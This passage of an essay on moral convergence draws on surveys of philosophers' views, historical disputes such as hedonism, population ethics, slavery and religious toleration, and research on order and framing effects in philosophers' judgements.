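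Boespflug replies that even opinions that aren't fully independent carry some weight, which is fair, but he doesn't say how much. He also finds it odd to accuse ethicists of groupthink when almost everyone who writes about moral disagreement has assumed that ethicists never agree on anything. But the two charges are compatible, since a group can share its politics and still disagree endlessly about theory.

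A more interesting reply is that disagreement about theory makes agreement on practical questions more impressive. If consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists each work out from their own theory that capital punishment is wrong, their verdicts are partly independent, which they wouldn't be if they all shared a theory. This assumes that philosophers get their verdicts from their theories. But many also adjust their theories to fit their verdicts, as when consequentialists amend their theory so that it doesn't require the surgeon in Transplant to kill his patient. Theories adjusted to fit the same convictions will naturally agree about them. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' normative commitments predict their views on particular issues, but we can't tell from that correlation which came first.

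Boespflug's last reply is that ethicists' politics doesn't predict their positions on most controversial issues. The conservatives in his first survey were not a partisan bloc, since 55% of them wanted stricter gun laws, 62% thought it wrong to test cosmetics on animals, and 47% thought capital punishment should be illegal. But politics does seem to predict views on abortion and physician-assisted death very well. Only 11% of the conservatives thought first-trimester abortion should be legal, compared with 91% of everyone who took a side, and only 21% thought physician-assisted death permissible, compared with 78% of specialists.

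These percentages also rest on very few people. With ten liberals to every conservative, the first survey can have included at most about 33 conservatives, and the second about four. Nearly all the second survey's figures for conservatives are multiples of 25%, as they would be with four respondents. Conservatives' support for legal first-trimester abortion was 11% in the first survey and 75% in the second, and the samples are too small to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

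Boespflug could have given more weight to the questions that split his respondents. Cutting police funding and giving preference by race or gender are both causes of the American left, so a group that took its ethics from its politics should have backed them solidly. Organ sales also fit the objection poorly. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, points out that half the American public supports payment while most bioethicists oppose it. American liberals have no obvious party line on this issue. Professional culture might explain the bioethicists' opposition instead. One commenter on *Survey* traces their caution to the field's origins as a response to abuses in medical research.

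Religion predicts some answers more strongly than one might expect among people who reflect for a living. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, 60.5% of theists denied that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. On euthanasia the figures were 75% and 3.7%. Bourget and Chalmers likewise found that philosophers' views on abortion cluster with their views on God, and two-thirds of their respondents were atheists, so the majority view on abortion partly reflects the majority view on religion. Philosophers have argued about God for as long as they have argued about ethics. Still, whether God exists is not itself a moral question, so perfectly informed people might agree about it and then disagree less about abortion and euthanasia. Forethought similarly allows for factual disagreement in general, since two people may clash over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different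 social consequences.

#### What happened with meat

Eating meat is a better test of whether studying ethics changes people's minds, because the prevailing culture approves of it. Pew Research Center found that 96% of American adults regard it as morally acceptable or not a moral issue. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, by Faunalytics, a group that collects research for animal advocates, reports their finding that 59.7% of ethicists considered it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 44.7% of other philosophers and 19.6% of the other professors.

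The professors in other departments work in the same universities and probably have similar politics, so academic culture alone is unlikely to explain why ethicists were three times as likely to condemn meat. Reflection might explain it. So might selection, if people who worry about animals are drawn to ethics. (Whatever the cause, the ethicists ate meat at about the same rate as everyone else.)

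If reflection was responsible, it made ethicists disagree more than their colleagues. Splitting each group into those who called eating meat bad and those who didn't gives an agreement index of 0.68 for the other professors and only 0.52 for the ethicists. The ethicists may eventually agree that eating meat is wrong, since a group moving from one consensus to another has to pass through a split. They may also stay divided, and a single survey can't show which will happen.

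Social pressure can also produce agreement that has nothing to do with reflection. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. This case suggests that pressure can change what people sincerely believe. It could therefore still have shaped the answers of Boespflug's respondents, even though they answered anonymously and had little reason to hide their opinions.

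### Agreement that depends on circumstances

Even if ethicists reached their practical agreement by reflecting, it might last only as long as present conditions do. Forethought's hedonist and preference theorist can support the same hospital today, but Forethought expects such alliances to break down once everyone has plenty of shared means such as health, wealth and autonomy, and people turn to the ends themselves.

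Some of the agreement in the surveys would not survive a change in circumstances. Ethicists largely condemn factory-farmed meat, but when Boespflug asked about humanely raised meat, their answers changed dramatically. People who object to animal suffering and people who object to using animals as food both oppose factory farming, but better farms would satisfy only the first group. Bioethicists show the same pattern on disability. Räsänen and colleagues report that almost everyone in Pierson's survey regarded blindness as a disadvantage, but 59% thought it would remain one in a justly designed society and 40% thought it is one only because society is unjust. While society is unjust, both groups can support much the same help for blind people, but they would disagree about whether a just society had any reason to prevent blindness.

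Forethought's argument is less persuasive about prohibitions than about goods. Health is useful whatever a person's plans are, but ethicists do not condemn slavery because abolition happens to serve their plans. They do condemn it for different reasons, though, and technology could create cases where those reasons lead to different conclusions too. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that serve people willingly, enjoy doing so, and are designed never to complain. Someone who opposes slavery only because it makes slaves miserable would not object to owning such minds, but someone who thinks that no person may own another would object as strongly as ever, provided that the minds count as persons.

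The best counterexample in the surveys is the experience machine, which most philosophers would refuse to enter despite the pleasure it offers. They seem to agree at least that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters for its own sake. That rules out a future of pleasure alone for most of them, but leaves open which other future they would choose.

Philosophers were much less united on other choices that advanced technology might bring. In the PhilPapers survey, 44.9% would choose immortality and 41.3% would not. Asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, 54.2% said the person would die and 27.5% said the person would survive. Two people who agree completely about the value of human life could still disagree about whether the procedure saves someone or kills them.

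## Long ethical disputes and how some of them ended

Surveys of philosophers go back only to 2009, but written arguments about ethics go back more than two thousand years, so we can follow a single dispute for centuries and see whether reflection settled it. Some of the oldest disputes are still open. Others, like the one over slavery, ended so completely that it is now hard to imagine holding the losing view. But a dispute can end because people reflected or because one side lost a war, and only the first is evidence that reflection converges.

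### Whether pleasure is the only good

In Plato's *Philebus*, written in the fourth century BC, a young man called Protarchus defends the claim that pleasure is the good. Socrates asks whether he would accept a life full of the greatest pleasures but without memory, knowledge or true belief. In such a life he would not remember his pleasures or even realise that he was enjoying himself, and Socrates compares it to the life of a mollusc. Protarchus gives in, and the two also reject a life of thought without any pleasure. They settle on a mixture in which pleasure ranks fairly low.

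Epicurus, born a few years after Plato died, kept the claim that pleasure is the good but defined pleasure differently. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he writes that the goal of life is freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance, which people reach through good judgement rather than feasting. Thinking therefore matters again, but only as a means to that freedom.

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham treated pleasure as a quantity that varies in intensity, duration and a few other respects. He later wrote that the children's game of push-pin is more valuable than poetry if it gives more pleasure. John Stuart Mill found this hard to accept, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed that some pleasures are better in kind, and that we can identify them by asking people who have experienced both sorts which they prefer. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill had given up hedonism without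 noticing, because if two experiences contain equal amounts of pleasure and one is still better, something other than pleasure must make it better. Moore also quoted at length, and agreed with, the passage in Plato's *Philebus* arguing that a life of pleasure without thought or memory would be the life of a mollusc.

Hedonism then went out of fashion, and the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974, seemed to many philosophers to refute it. But it has had able defenders since. Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), treated pleasure as an attitude that people take towards things, and showed that a hedonist could give extra weight to pleasure taken in what is true, which can explain why someone should stay out of the machine. Others have attacked the thought experiment. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and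 close to half chose to stay, which suggests that some people who refuse to plug in just dislike change. Peter Singer, who had long held that satisfying preferences is what matters, adopted hedonism in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek.

Because of these arguments, hardly anyone now defends the view that Protarchus gave up, and hedonists understand much better what their position commits them to. But people who know all the arguments still disagree about whether anything besides pleasure is good in itself, and Singer's conversion to hedonism went against the majority view.

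### Whether self-interest or the impartial good has the final say

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, found a disagreement of this kind within his own thinking. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he tried to combine the main ways of deciding what to do into a single system. He thought he could reconcile common-sense morality with utilitarianism, but he could not reconcile utilitarianism with egoism, the view that each person has most reason to pursue their own happiness.

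Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. But he also thought that the difference between people is real and fundamental, so each of us can reasonably care especially about how our own life goes. If God rewards the virtuous after death, the two principles never conflict in the end. Sidgwick refused to assume this just because it would make ethics tidier. He called the problem the "dualism of practical reason", and "failure" is the last word of the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*.

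Moore tried to dissolve the problem by arguing that "good for me" makes no sense, because whatever is good is simply good. This is hard to accept, since most people think they understand quite well what it is for something to be good for them. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offered a subtler argument against egoism. Egoists think I must give weight to desires I'll have in thirty years, but needn't give weight to yours. If I may ignore desires because they aren't mine, Parfit asked, why may I not ignore desires because they aren't mine *now*? The egoist has to defend a position halfway between living for the moment and caring about everyone. Even so, Parfit's later *On What Matters* (2011) allows that when our own interests conflict with the impartial good, we often have sufficient reason to choose either, which leaves much of Sidgwick's dualism in place.

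In 2012 de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to break the tie between egoism and impartial benevolence by appealing to evolution. They argued that we should distrust the intuition behind egoism because natural selection would have made us favour ourselves whether or not we have reason to. Selection does not explain the intuition behind impartial benevolence, they said. Guy Kahane answered in 2014 that natural selection would also have made us hate suffering whether or not it is bad. If the argument undermines egoism, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad, which a utilitarian can hardly do without.

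Sidgwick's case is a problem for anyone who expects reflection to converge, because he was as careful and as fair to his opponents as any moral philosopher has been, and he still could not reconcile his own views.

### How to value populations of different sizes

Sidgwick also noticed that maximizing total happiness may require a larger population than maximizing average happiness. Few philosophers pursued the point until Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons*. He showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit hoped someone would find a theory that avoided this implication and others just as bad. He called it Theory X but did not find it himself.

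The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and several philosophers have since proved that no theory can have every feature people want here. A simple version of the result uses three principles and assumes that we can measure welfare and that any life above zero is worth living.

1. If a change makes everyone who already exists better off, and also adds people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
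2. If two populations are the same size, and one has more total welfare and shares it equally while the other shares it unequally, the equal one is better.
3. If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Now compare three worlds.

| World | People and welfare | Total welfare (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
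| B | The same 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| C | The same people as in B, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

B is better than A by principle 1, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. C is better than B by principle 2. C is therefore better than A by principle 3, so a trillion people with lives barely worth living are better than ten billion with wonderful ones. The numbers are only an illustration, since we can bring the final level of welfare as close to zero as we like by adding enough people in B whose lives are only just worth living.

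The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must reject at least one of the three principles. Someone who ranks worlds by average welfare rejects principle 1, but must then accept that adding people in slightly milder agony improves a world where everyone is in agony. Larry Temkin has questioned principle 3, but giving it up makes it hard to say what choosing the best option means. In a 2008 defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, Michael Huemer keeps all three principles. Gustaf Arrhenius has tried to rule out ways of escaping the problem by proving a series of theorems from weaker premises. One premise is only that a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off than that. Hardly anyone denies this, but people can still reject one of his other premises.

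Twenty-nine philosophers and economists published a joint statement about the Repugnant Conclusion in the journal *Utilitas* in 2021. Although they favour different theories, they agreed that a theory of population can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Dropping this test leaves more theories under consideration than before.

### How the dispute over slavery ended

Aristotle's *Politics* mentions opponents of slavery who thought it unjust because it rested on force. He replied that some people lack the capacity to deliberate and are better off with a master. Thoughtful people therefore already disagreed about slavery in the fourth century BC, and the critics made almost no progress for roughly two thousand years.

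Eighteenth-century abolitionists had strong arguments. They appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, and they pointed to Africans whose abilities contradicted Aristotle's premise that some people are slaves by nature. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read autobiography in 1789. But slaveholders also accepted the Golden Rule and cited the Bible in their defence, and many insisted that their slaves were content.

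Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has studied abolition for many years, thinks that argument alone would not have corrected slavery's defenders. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes many volumes arguing that slaves were happier than wage workers in the northern United States. Yet slaves kept escaping to the north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. On her view, moral principles are ones that everyone could accept together, so each escape and each broken tool was evidence against any principle that allowed slavery. Someone who rejects that view can still accept the escapes as evidence that slaves were not content.

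Anderson uses Condorcet, the mathematician behind the theorem about majorities, to show what happens without such evidence. He saw that slavery violated people's rights, but proposed waiting decades to free most slaves, partly to spare the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. Yet he demanded equal rights for women at once. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, and it is hard to think of a better explanation, since Condorcet was as quick and careful a thinker in one case as in the other.

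Former slaves' testimony also mattered. According to a review of David Blight's *A Slave No More* in the magazine *America*, the narratives they published before the Civil War were written to win converts to abolition and were verified with great care. Freed people also influenced what replaced slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States they contested the terms of their work, and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

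The historian Eric Williams gave a less flattering explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the British slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807, and that abolition seriously damaged the colonies. If Drescher is right, a loss of profitability does not explain why Britain gave up slavery.

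Power explains much of what happened next. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by fighting for it. A large revolt in Jamaica helped convince British politicians that slavery could not last, and Parliament abolished it shortly afterwards, in 1833, and paid the owners £20 million. Britain used its navy and diplomacy to push other countries into giving up the slave trade. Ending slavery in the United States took a civil war.

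Argument and testimony seem to have changed the minds of many people in Britain and the northern United States, most of whom owned no slaves. The slaveholders themselves were mostly not persuaded. Other people outvoted them, compensated them or defeated them in war, and it was largely later generations, who had no fortunes at stake, who came to agree that slavery was wrong. This fits both the idea that people converge once they are free of bias and the idea that children adopt the morality of whoever won.

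Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, thinks abolition might never have happened. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but a lasting and successful movement against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent attempts. Their absence is good evidence that reflection doesn't reliably lead societies to reject slavery under the conditions in which most people have lived. It is weaker evidence that abolition was pure luck, because earlier societies lacked cheap printing, a large reading public and a parliament that could be petitioned. Abolition might have been likely wherever those existed, but there are too few separate cases to check.

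### How religious persecution lost its defenders

Few philosophers now defend executing heretics, but Thomas Aquinas did. He reasoned that if rulers may execute forgers for corrupting money, they may certainly execute people who stubbornly corrupt the faith, which matters far more. The argument makes some sense given his beliefs about hell.

In 1553 the authorities in Geneva burned Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity. Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar, protested that killing a man does not defend a doctrine. John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) added that force cannot produce sincere belief. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, pointed out that force might make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and so lead them to sincere belief indirectly. Locke came to rely more on another argument, that every ruler thinks his own religion is true, so a policy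 of enforcing the true religion would in practice mean that each ruler enforced his own.

While philosophers argued about toleration, events also favored it. European rulers had tried for more than a century to restore religious unity by force, with great loss of life, and had failed. Many of the early settlements were truces between sides that would have preferred to win. In England, dissenters such as the Quakers kept meeting openly even as the jails filled with them. Places with several religions, like the Dutch Republic and Pennsylvania, did not collapse, although defenders of persecution had predicted they would. Still, toleration spread slowly and unevenly. Locke himself excluded atheists because he thought their promises could not be trusted. The Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom only in 1965, and some governments still punish people for leaving their religion.

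Much of the disagreement about persecution and slavery concerned matters of fact. People could find out whether a society with two churches would fall apart, or whether slaves wanted to be free, and experience counted against one side. Nobody has thought of an experience that would count against one side in the dispute over whether pleasure is the only good, or over which of the three population principles to give up. If that difference explains why some disputes ended and others didn't, the ones that ended are a poor guide to whether the rest will.

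### Whether moral truth explains the convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, Huemer (2016) argues that humanity has been growing more liberal for centuries, by which he means more committed to the equality and dignity of individuals and more opposed to needless violence and coercion. In 1800 no country was a real democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Attitudes to torture, war, conquest and the status of women have shifted in the same direction. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have slowly been discovering this.

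On his account, at any time some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice a few of their society's mistakes, though they need not be especially wise. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so the society corrects some of those mistakes, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. Locke did not extend toleration to atheists, but once people had accepted his limited version, they could see that it should cover atheists too.

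Huemer admits that one could explain each change separately, for instance by saying that slavery suited farming better than industry. But he argues that it would then be a remarkable coincidence that so many changes fit one coherent outlook. This is his best argument, but it works only if the changes happened independently, and they did not. In a 2014 interview with Simon Cushing, Anderson notes that American feminism grew out of abolitionism, and that British abolitionists invented the methods that later campaigns copied, including local chapters, petitions and slogans. If one successful movement inspired the others, we should expect their causes to fit together whether or not they were right.

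Patrick Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* collects other explanations of convergence that don't involve moral truth. In a classic experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room gave very different reports of how a spot of light was moving, but their reports converged when they had to give them in front of the group. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule paid a special tax, which gave them an incentive to convert, and later generations sincerely held beliefs their ancestors might have adopted to save money. Scandinavian nobles were drawn to Christianity partly by the wealth of Christians. Hassan also considers Nietzsche's suggestion that equality spreads because it protects the weak, who are numerous. This would explain a long trend toward equality without appealing to coincidence.

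Hassan goes too far in holding that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Huemer's argument, since an argument to the best explanation can survive rivals that are possible but unlikely. But he is right that only detailed history can show which explanation is correct. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that the historical evidence fits anti-realism better. Hassan limits his own argument to ordinary people and doesn't apply it to moral philosophers.

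In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, so that we don't have to assume our present views are right. If a change came about because people corrected their biases or tried out new ways of living and learned from the results, we have reason to think it was an improvement. Abolition does well by this test, and forced conversion does badly. The test is attractive, but it won't always give a clear result, because most large changes involved both learning and force. A good process also doesn't guarantee that everyone who went through it would reach the same views.

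Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay on convergence, doubt that the trend would continue even if it has been an improvement so far. They note that modern people will tend to approve of modern values because their own values came from the same source. They also suggest several ways the trend may have depended on circumstances. Liberalism may be a single movement that happened to win, and another might have taken its place if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal societies may have prospered because they suit industrial economies, and they could lose that advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because doing so helps them trade and avoid war.

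They also question how much progress there has been. Huemer struggles to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but his list leaves out animals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. A defender of Huemer could fairly answer that people mostly avoid thinking about what happens on these farms and do not approve of it. But this still shows how much worse practice can get while declared values improve.

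It is not clear that the world's values have been converging lately. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, although neighbouring countries became more alike.

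### Those who cannot argue for themselves

Anderson's account of abolition, if it is right, gives another reason not to expect the same success everywhere. Slaves could escape, rebel and write books, and women and workers could organise and strike. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens, which people kill at a rate of around 200 million a day, can do none of this. Animals' behaviour can supply a little evidence, and since the 1970s scientists have tested which kinds of housing hens prefer, but the hens depend on humans to run the tests and to care about the results.

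On many views it is good to create happy lives, and if those views are correct, deciding not to create them could be an enormous loss. Nobody would ever complain about it, because the people concerned would never exist. Digital minds could also be designed never to complain. These cases would have to be settled almost entirely by the reflection of people who aren't affected, a method that worked badly for Condorcet.

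### Measuring progress in philosophy

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers, an organiser of the PhilPapers survey, proposes a way to measure whether philosophers are settling their disputes. He defines collective convergence over a period as the increase in agreement on whichever answer is dominant at the end. He counts only questions that people regarded as big at the start of the period, because a field's current big questions are likely to be ones on which people disagree. He uses mathematics and the natural sciences as his benchmark.

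By that standard, Chalmers finds that philosophers have not converged much. Of the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900, about ten had been clearly solved and seven partly solved when Chalmers wrote. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Chalmers has no surveys from 1809 or 1909, so his conclusion is an informed guess, but the PhilPapers surveys also suggest little convergence in normative ethics, since they found no growth in agreement between 2009 and 2020.

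He allows that philosophers may have converged on some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal. But he thinks this reflects convergence across society, which makes it doubtful evidence of what philosophical reflection can do on its own.

He explains the rest by saying that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up too much. Arguments therefore produce what he calls sophisticated disagreement, in which each side drops the crude versions of its view and keeps the refined ones. The debate over hedonism since Plato is a good example. The population theorem is an even clearer one, because everyone accepts the proof but people still reject different premises.

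The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, a moderate optimist, thinks this picture depends on confusing topics with questions. He argues on OUPblog that a topic such as the relation between mind and body can last for ever while the questions about it change and get answered. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine asked how meaning is possible if behaviour must determine it and yet does not. Most philosophers now reject the assumption that behaviour must determine meaning, so Quine's question is solved, though people still argue about meaning.

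Stoljar's examples in that piece don't come from ethics, but one could find some that do. Bentham believed that people desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and few philosophers now agree with him. That was a real question about hedonism, and it has more or less been answered. But it was about what people do want, and the answer left open whether anything besides pleasure is worth wanting. That lasting topic is the one that matters for whether reflection converges, because two people who agree on every question philosophers have closed could still want very different futures.

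Bryan Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, argues that philosophers agree on thousands of substantive claims but overlook them because they spend their time on the controversial ones. Some of the agreed claims are basic, such as that a belief can be reasonable and still false. Others are about reasons, such as that a theory faces a particular serious objection, or are conditional, such as that if one view is true then another must be. He also suspects that physicists could easily list thirty questions on which they disagree as much as philosophers do on those in the PhilPapers survey.

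Ethics has plenty of agreement of this sort. Almost everyone in the field would accept that the Repugnant Conclusion is a serious objection to the total view, and that the three population principles jointly imply it. Frances concedes, however, that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that occupied philosophers in 1915, and that the same claim would clearly be false of physics or biology. Conditional agreement also gives limited help to anyone who has to act. A government deciding how large a future population to aim for can learn from the theorem that it must give up a principle or accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would still have to choose between them.

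## What shapes philosophers' moral views

Philosophers who work on population ethics accept the same proof but respond to it differently. Whether better reflection would lead them to agree depends on why their responses differ.

Philosophers may disagree because at least one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking a relevant fact, reasoning badly or being swayed by a bias. Better reflection would correct the mistake and might end the disagreement. They may also disagree because they care most about different things, which reflection may have no reason to change. Upbringing, training and temperament are harder to classify, because they can lead people into mistakes and can also give them their starting points.

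### Ignorance of the facts

Some moral realists think that ignorance of ordinary facts causes most moral disagreement. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral ones. Wedgwood gives Aristotle's defence of slavery as an example. It relied on the belief that non-Greeks were mentally inferior, which any educated person can now find out is false.

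In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) argues that explanations like this nearly always fail. One reason is that claims that sound factual often contain a moral judgement. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, doubted that Jews were really human. He was writing to Jews, so he can hardly have thought they lacked the intelligence to follow him. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. He was right that they denied it, but wrong about how much that mattered to their moral status.

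Another reason is that people often defend a moral view with facts that did not lead them to it. Someone might say that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease, but would probably still want them dead after learning that they don't. Smyth thinks views on capital punishment are similar. He asks readers whether they would change sides if their opponents turned out to be right about deterrence, and bets that most would not.

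Smyth also offers a rough calculation. Suppose that gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual reasoning explains the rest. If we pair beliefs at random, both rest on gut feeling in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of pairs, and both rest on factual reasoning in 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. In the remaining 38%, which contain one belief of each kind, correcting the facts might or might not help. The 75% is an assumption, which Smyth calls conservative because the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks reasoning only rarely produces moral judgements, but many psychologists think Haidt underrates reasoning.

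Smyth takes his cases from history and public debate. Factual ignorance seems to explain even less of philosophers' disagreement about moral theory, because philosophers stipulate the facts in their examples. Everyone who argues about Transplant knows that five patients will live if the surgeon kills one. But facts matter more on practical questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65.3% of respondents accepted that some fish are conscious and 14.7% rejected it. A philosopher who thinks that fish feel nothing has much less reason to object to fishing.

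Smyth also claims that moral disagreement among real people is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we cannot know what such reasoners would believe. If consequentialism is true, for example, they would have to know every effect of an action until the end of the universe. This claim would undermine any attempt to learn about reflective endpoints from philosophers. But we don't need to know what ideal reasoners would believe to have some evidence about whether they would agree. If people disagree today for reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance or error, then removing ignorance and error probably wouldn't make them agree. Smyth is right, though, that counting who believes what is not enough without some idea of why they believe it.

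### Errors of reasoning

Philosophers seem to make fewer simple mistakes than other people. Psychologists often measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do reflective people agree about ethics?*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports that people with a doctorate in philosophy, or studying for one, scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on such tests than others. With a gap of that size, a random philosopher would outscore a random non-philosopher about 59% of the time.

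Byrd uses this result against Sidgwick, who wrote that all reflective persons had largely recognised a connection between happiness and right action. Byrd says that philosophers are reflective, yet fewer than a quarter of them were consequentialists in 2009. One of his readers objected that deontologists can also believe in the connection while thinking that other things matter too. That seems right, and Byrd conceded part of the point. Another reader listed studies in which people who score well on reasoning tests hold more socially liberal views, as Huemer's account of moral progress would predict. Byrd answered that the link might depend on something else, and that some would point to the dominance of liberals in universities.

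We can also ask whether careful thinkers favour a particular moral theory. In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd gave reflection tests and philosophical questions to 1,299 people, including philosophers and laypeople. People with higher reflection scores were more likely to be atheists and more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in a trolley case. But most of the correlations disappeared once he controlled for other differences, such as education, personality, age and gender. The remaining correlations he reports were with views about God, proper names, and whether science reveals the fundamental nature of the world, not with views about moral theory.

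If carelessness led philosophers to accept, say, deontology, then careful philosophers should tend to reject it. Byrd found no robust link of this kind, which is some evidence that better reasoning wouldn't settle the dispute between the main theories. The evidence is not strong, because these tests only detect people who answer too quickly. A philosopher could solve every puzzle and still defend a theory because of a subtle fallacy.

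### Biased judgements

The order in which people read two moral cases shouldn't affect what they think of either. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment in which the order of paired cases affected philosophers' judgments as much as non-philosophers'. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem. Others compared drunk drivers who killed someone with drunk drivers who by luck didn't, or harming someone with failing to help.

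The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Pushing a man in front of a trolley uses him as a means, whereas diverting the trolley towards him kills him as a side effect. Among philosophers who judged the diversion case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged the pushing case first. Schwitzgebel summarised this result in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012).

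In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. One was Switch, a version of the original trolley problem with a runaway boxcar. The other was either Push, a version of Footbridge in which the victim is a hiker, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

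The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the case, and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the cases as the others.

On a scale where higher numbers are worse, all participants together rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push and Switch got the same rating from 24% of people when Switch came first and from 45% when Push came first. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker seem to judge diverting the boxcar more harshly to stay consistent.

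Philosophers showed order effects about as large as other people's, and so did philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said their opinion had been stable before the experiment. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, so the specialists may have been no more biased than their colleagues, but order clearly affected them. Being told to reflect made people less likely to rate the cases equally, but it did not shrink the order effect.

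The wording of a case mattered even more. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description said how many would "be saved", and 79% chose it when an equivalent description said how many would "die". The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

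Some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", so it could be rational for them to respond to the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second case as much as the first, but answers to the second case were closer to an even split.

The evidence on principles was more mixed. This time, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. But 32% of the philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. Philosophers may be more inclined than other people to adjust their principles to fit their latest verdicts. Such adjustments are part of reflective equilibrium, but they can carry a bias from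 a single case into a general principle.

#### Order effects in the PhilPapers survey

Bourget and Chalmers also found an order effect. Among respondents who chose either to divert the trolley or not to, 89.2% would divert it if they answered that question before seeing Footbridge, compared with 77.5% if they saw Footbridge first. (One table in their article appears to have these figures reversed, but their text, their more detailed figures and earlier experiments all support this direction.) Nearly all the difference came from people who would not push the man in Footbridge. Among them, support for diverting the trolley was 83.6% when that question came first and 67.1% when Footbridge did. Almost everyone who would push would also divert, whatever the order.

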